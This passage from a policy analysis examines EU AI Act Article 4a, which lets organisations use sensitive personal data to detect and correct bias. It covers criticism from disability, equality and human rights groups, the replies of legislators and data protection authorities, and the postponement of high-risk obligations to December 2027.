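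Finally, the agency could look for birthplaces, photographs or languages in the applications it already has. This requires no new questions, but applicants supplied these details to get a job, so the agency would need to satisfy the GDPR's rules on repurposing data as well as Article 4a. It would also normally have to tell applicants what it was doing.

The safest course would be to ask applicants on a separate, optional form and delete the labels once the agency had fixed any problem.

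### Objections from disability, equality and human rights groups

EDF, which represents organisations of people with disabilities, agrees that developers should find and correct bias but calls this way of doing it "highly problematic". It objects that organisations can use sensitive data without people's consent, and that companies and public bodies will often decide for themselves when they need the data and how much to use. It adds that a ban on re-using data achieves little if nobody checks whether organisations obey it.

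People lose control over their data when their consent is not required, but the 2024 exception did not require consent either. Article 4a extends the same approach to many more organisations. Requiring consent would also weaken audits if the people who refused differed from those who agreed. The lack of a consent requirement matters less when an agency collects labels with a voluntary question, because applicants can leave it blank. It matters most when an organisation infers labels or takes them from existing files.

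The objection that organisations judge necessity for themselves is stronger. An organisation can start using sensitive data without anyone's approval and without notifying a regulator. A data protection authority can later examine its records and penalise it, but the authority first needs a reason to investigate.

EDF also fears that developers will use people with disabilities as a free source of valuable data. Its examples are sign-language systems, which may record people's faces and movements, and speech recognition, which may need the voices of people with unusual speech patterns. This concern applies more to correcting bias than to detecting it. An auditor needs labels only long enough to count results, but a developer may correct a speech system by training it on disabled people's recordings. The developer could then keep profiting from the improved product even after deleting the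 recordings.

Two European networks, Equinet for equality bodies and ENNHRI for national human rights institutions, were more supportive. In a joint statement, they generally endorsed the wider permission but warned that it could make collecting sensitive data normal without doing much to reduce bias. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, forwarded the statement to the Dutch senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The networks wanted the law to distinguish between collecting data to audit a finished system and collecting it during development. They argued that both could be legitimate, but that the permission should depend on a demonstrated need and on specific duties to prevent discrimination.

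This is a good criticism of Article 4a, because the permission is much wider than the duty to test. An organisation could collect sensitive data, find a gap and fail to correct it without breaking Article 4a, though it might break anti-discrimination law. Large-scale collection is still far from certain, since the conditions are demanding and organisations have little incentive to look for evidence against themselves. The greater risk may be that too few organisations use the permission.

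### The legislators' reply

The European Parliament and Council argue in the regulation's preamble that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. They consider the old exception too narrow because organisations that use high-risk systems can also introduce bias, and so can systems outside the high-risk category. Their example is a scoring tool for permit or licence applications, which could effectively shut some groups out of a public service. They say the wider permission keeps the limits and safeguards of Article 10(5).

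This is a reasonable case for extending the permission to employers and public bodies. A developer testing only its own model would not notice if staff later widened a gap between groups, as they did in the Dutch student-grant checks. The reply is weaker on supervision, because keeping the old safeguards does not ensure that anyone will check the much larger number of organisations that can now use the permission.

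The EU's data protection authorities had made a similar argument for the extension in January 2026. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), the board of national authorities and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions acknowledged that using special category data creates risks, but added that undetected bias could harm more people and that no list of high-risk systems could include every dangerous one. However, they objected to the Commission's draft, which had replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk providers and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. In their press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), they called for the data to be available only where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious".

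The final text met some of the critics' requests.

| Request | Who made it | Did the final text meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the "strictly necessary" test | Data protection authorities, equality and human rights networks | Yes |
| Limit the extension to serious cases | Data protection authorities | Partly: it lists the kinds of harm that count, but has no separate test of seriousness |
| Give examples of lower-risk systems that need the permission | Data protection authorities | Partly: it gives one, the scoring of permits and licences |
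| Make clear whether the extension creates a duty to test | Data protection authorities | Yes: it does not |
| Drop the words "as appropriate", which weakened the safeguards | Equality and human rights networks | Yes: all the conditions apply |
| Tie the use of data to specific anti-discrimination duties | Equality and human rights networks | Only for providers of high-risk systems |
| Exclude children's data | More than 80 children's and mental-health organisations and experts | No |

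Excluding children's data would have protected children from intrusive collection but made it harder to check whether software that marks exams or allocates school places treats ethnic groups differently.

The data protection authorities' opinion may have influenced the wording on necessity. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) reproduces a draft that EU governments were discussing in February, a month after the opinion and before the two networks published their statement. That draft already contained "strictly necessary" and the old safeguards.

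The authorities also stressed that they should be the main supervisors of data use under Article 4a. The article does not name a supervisor, but data protection law continues to apply, so the authorities keep their existing powers. The 2024 Act let equality bodies request documents about high-risk systems directly from the companies concerned. Under the amended Act, they must go through the authority that supervises the AI market, which has to respond without undue delay. Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. Even so, Equinet and ENNHRI feared that the extra step would cause delays and let the market authority filter what equality bodies received.

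### The delay until December 2027

Providers of high-risk hiring software were due to start checking it for bias on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027, along with the duties for other listed uses such as lending and education. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The networks replied that companies could comply without those standards, and that applicants would meanwhile face biased systems without the Act's full protection.

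Article 4a already applies, partly so that providers can test their systems before the duties begin. It had been in force for just over four months by early December 2026, so there is hardly any evidence of how organisations use it, how often they collect new labels or whether authorities check them.

The evidence may remain limited even after December 2027, because the new duties generally do not apply to high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline for their older software.

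Official guidance could resolve some of the uncertainty sooner. In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS said that the EDPB and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. Clarity on whether "process" includes collecting new labels would matter most to organisations like the recruitment agency, which cannot audit their decisions with data they already hold.
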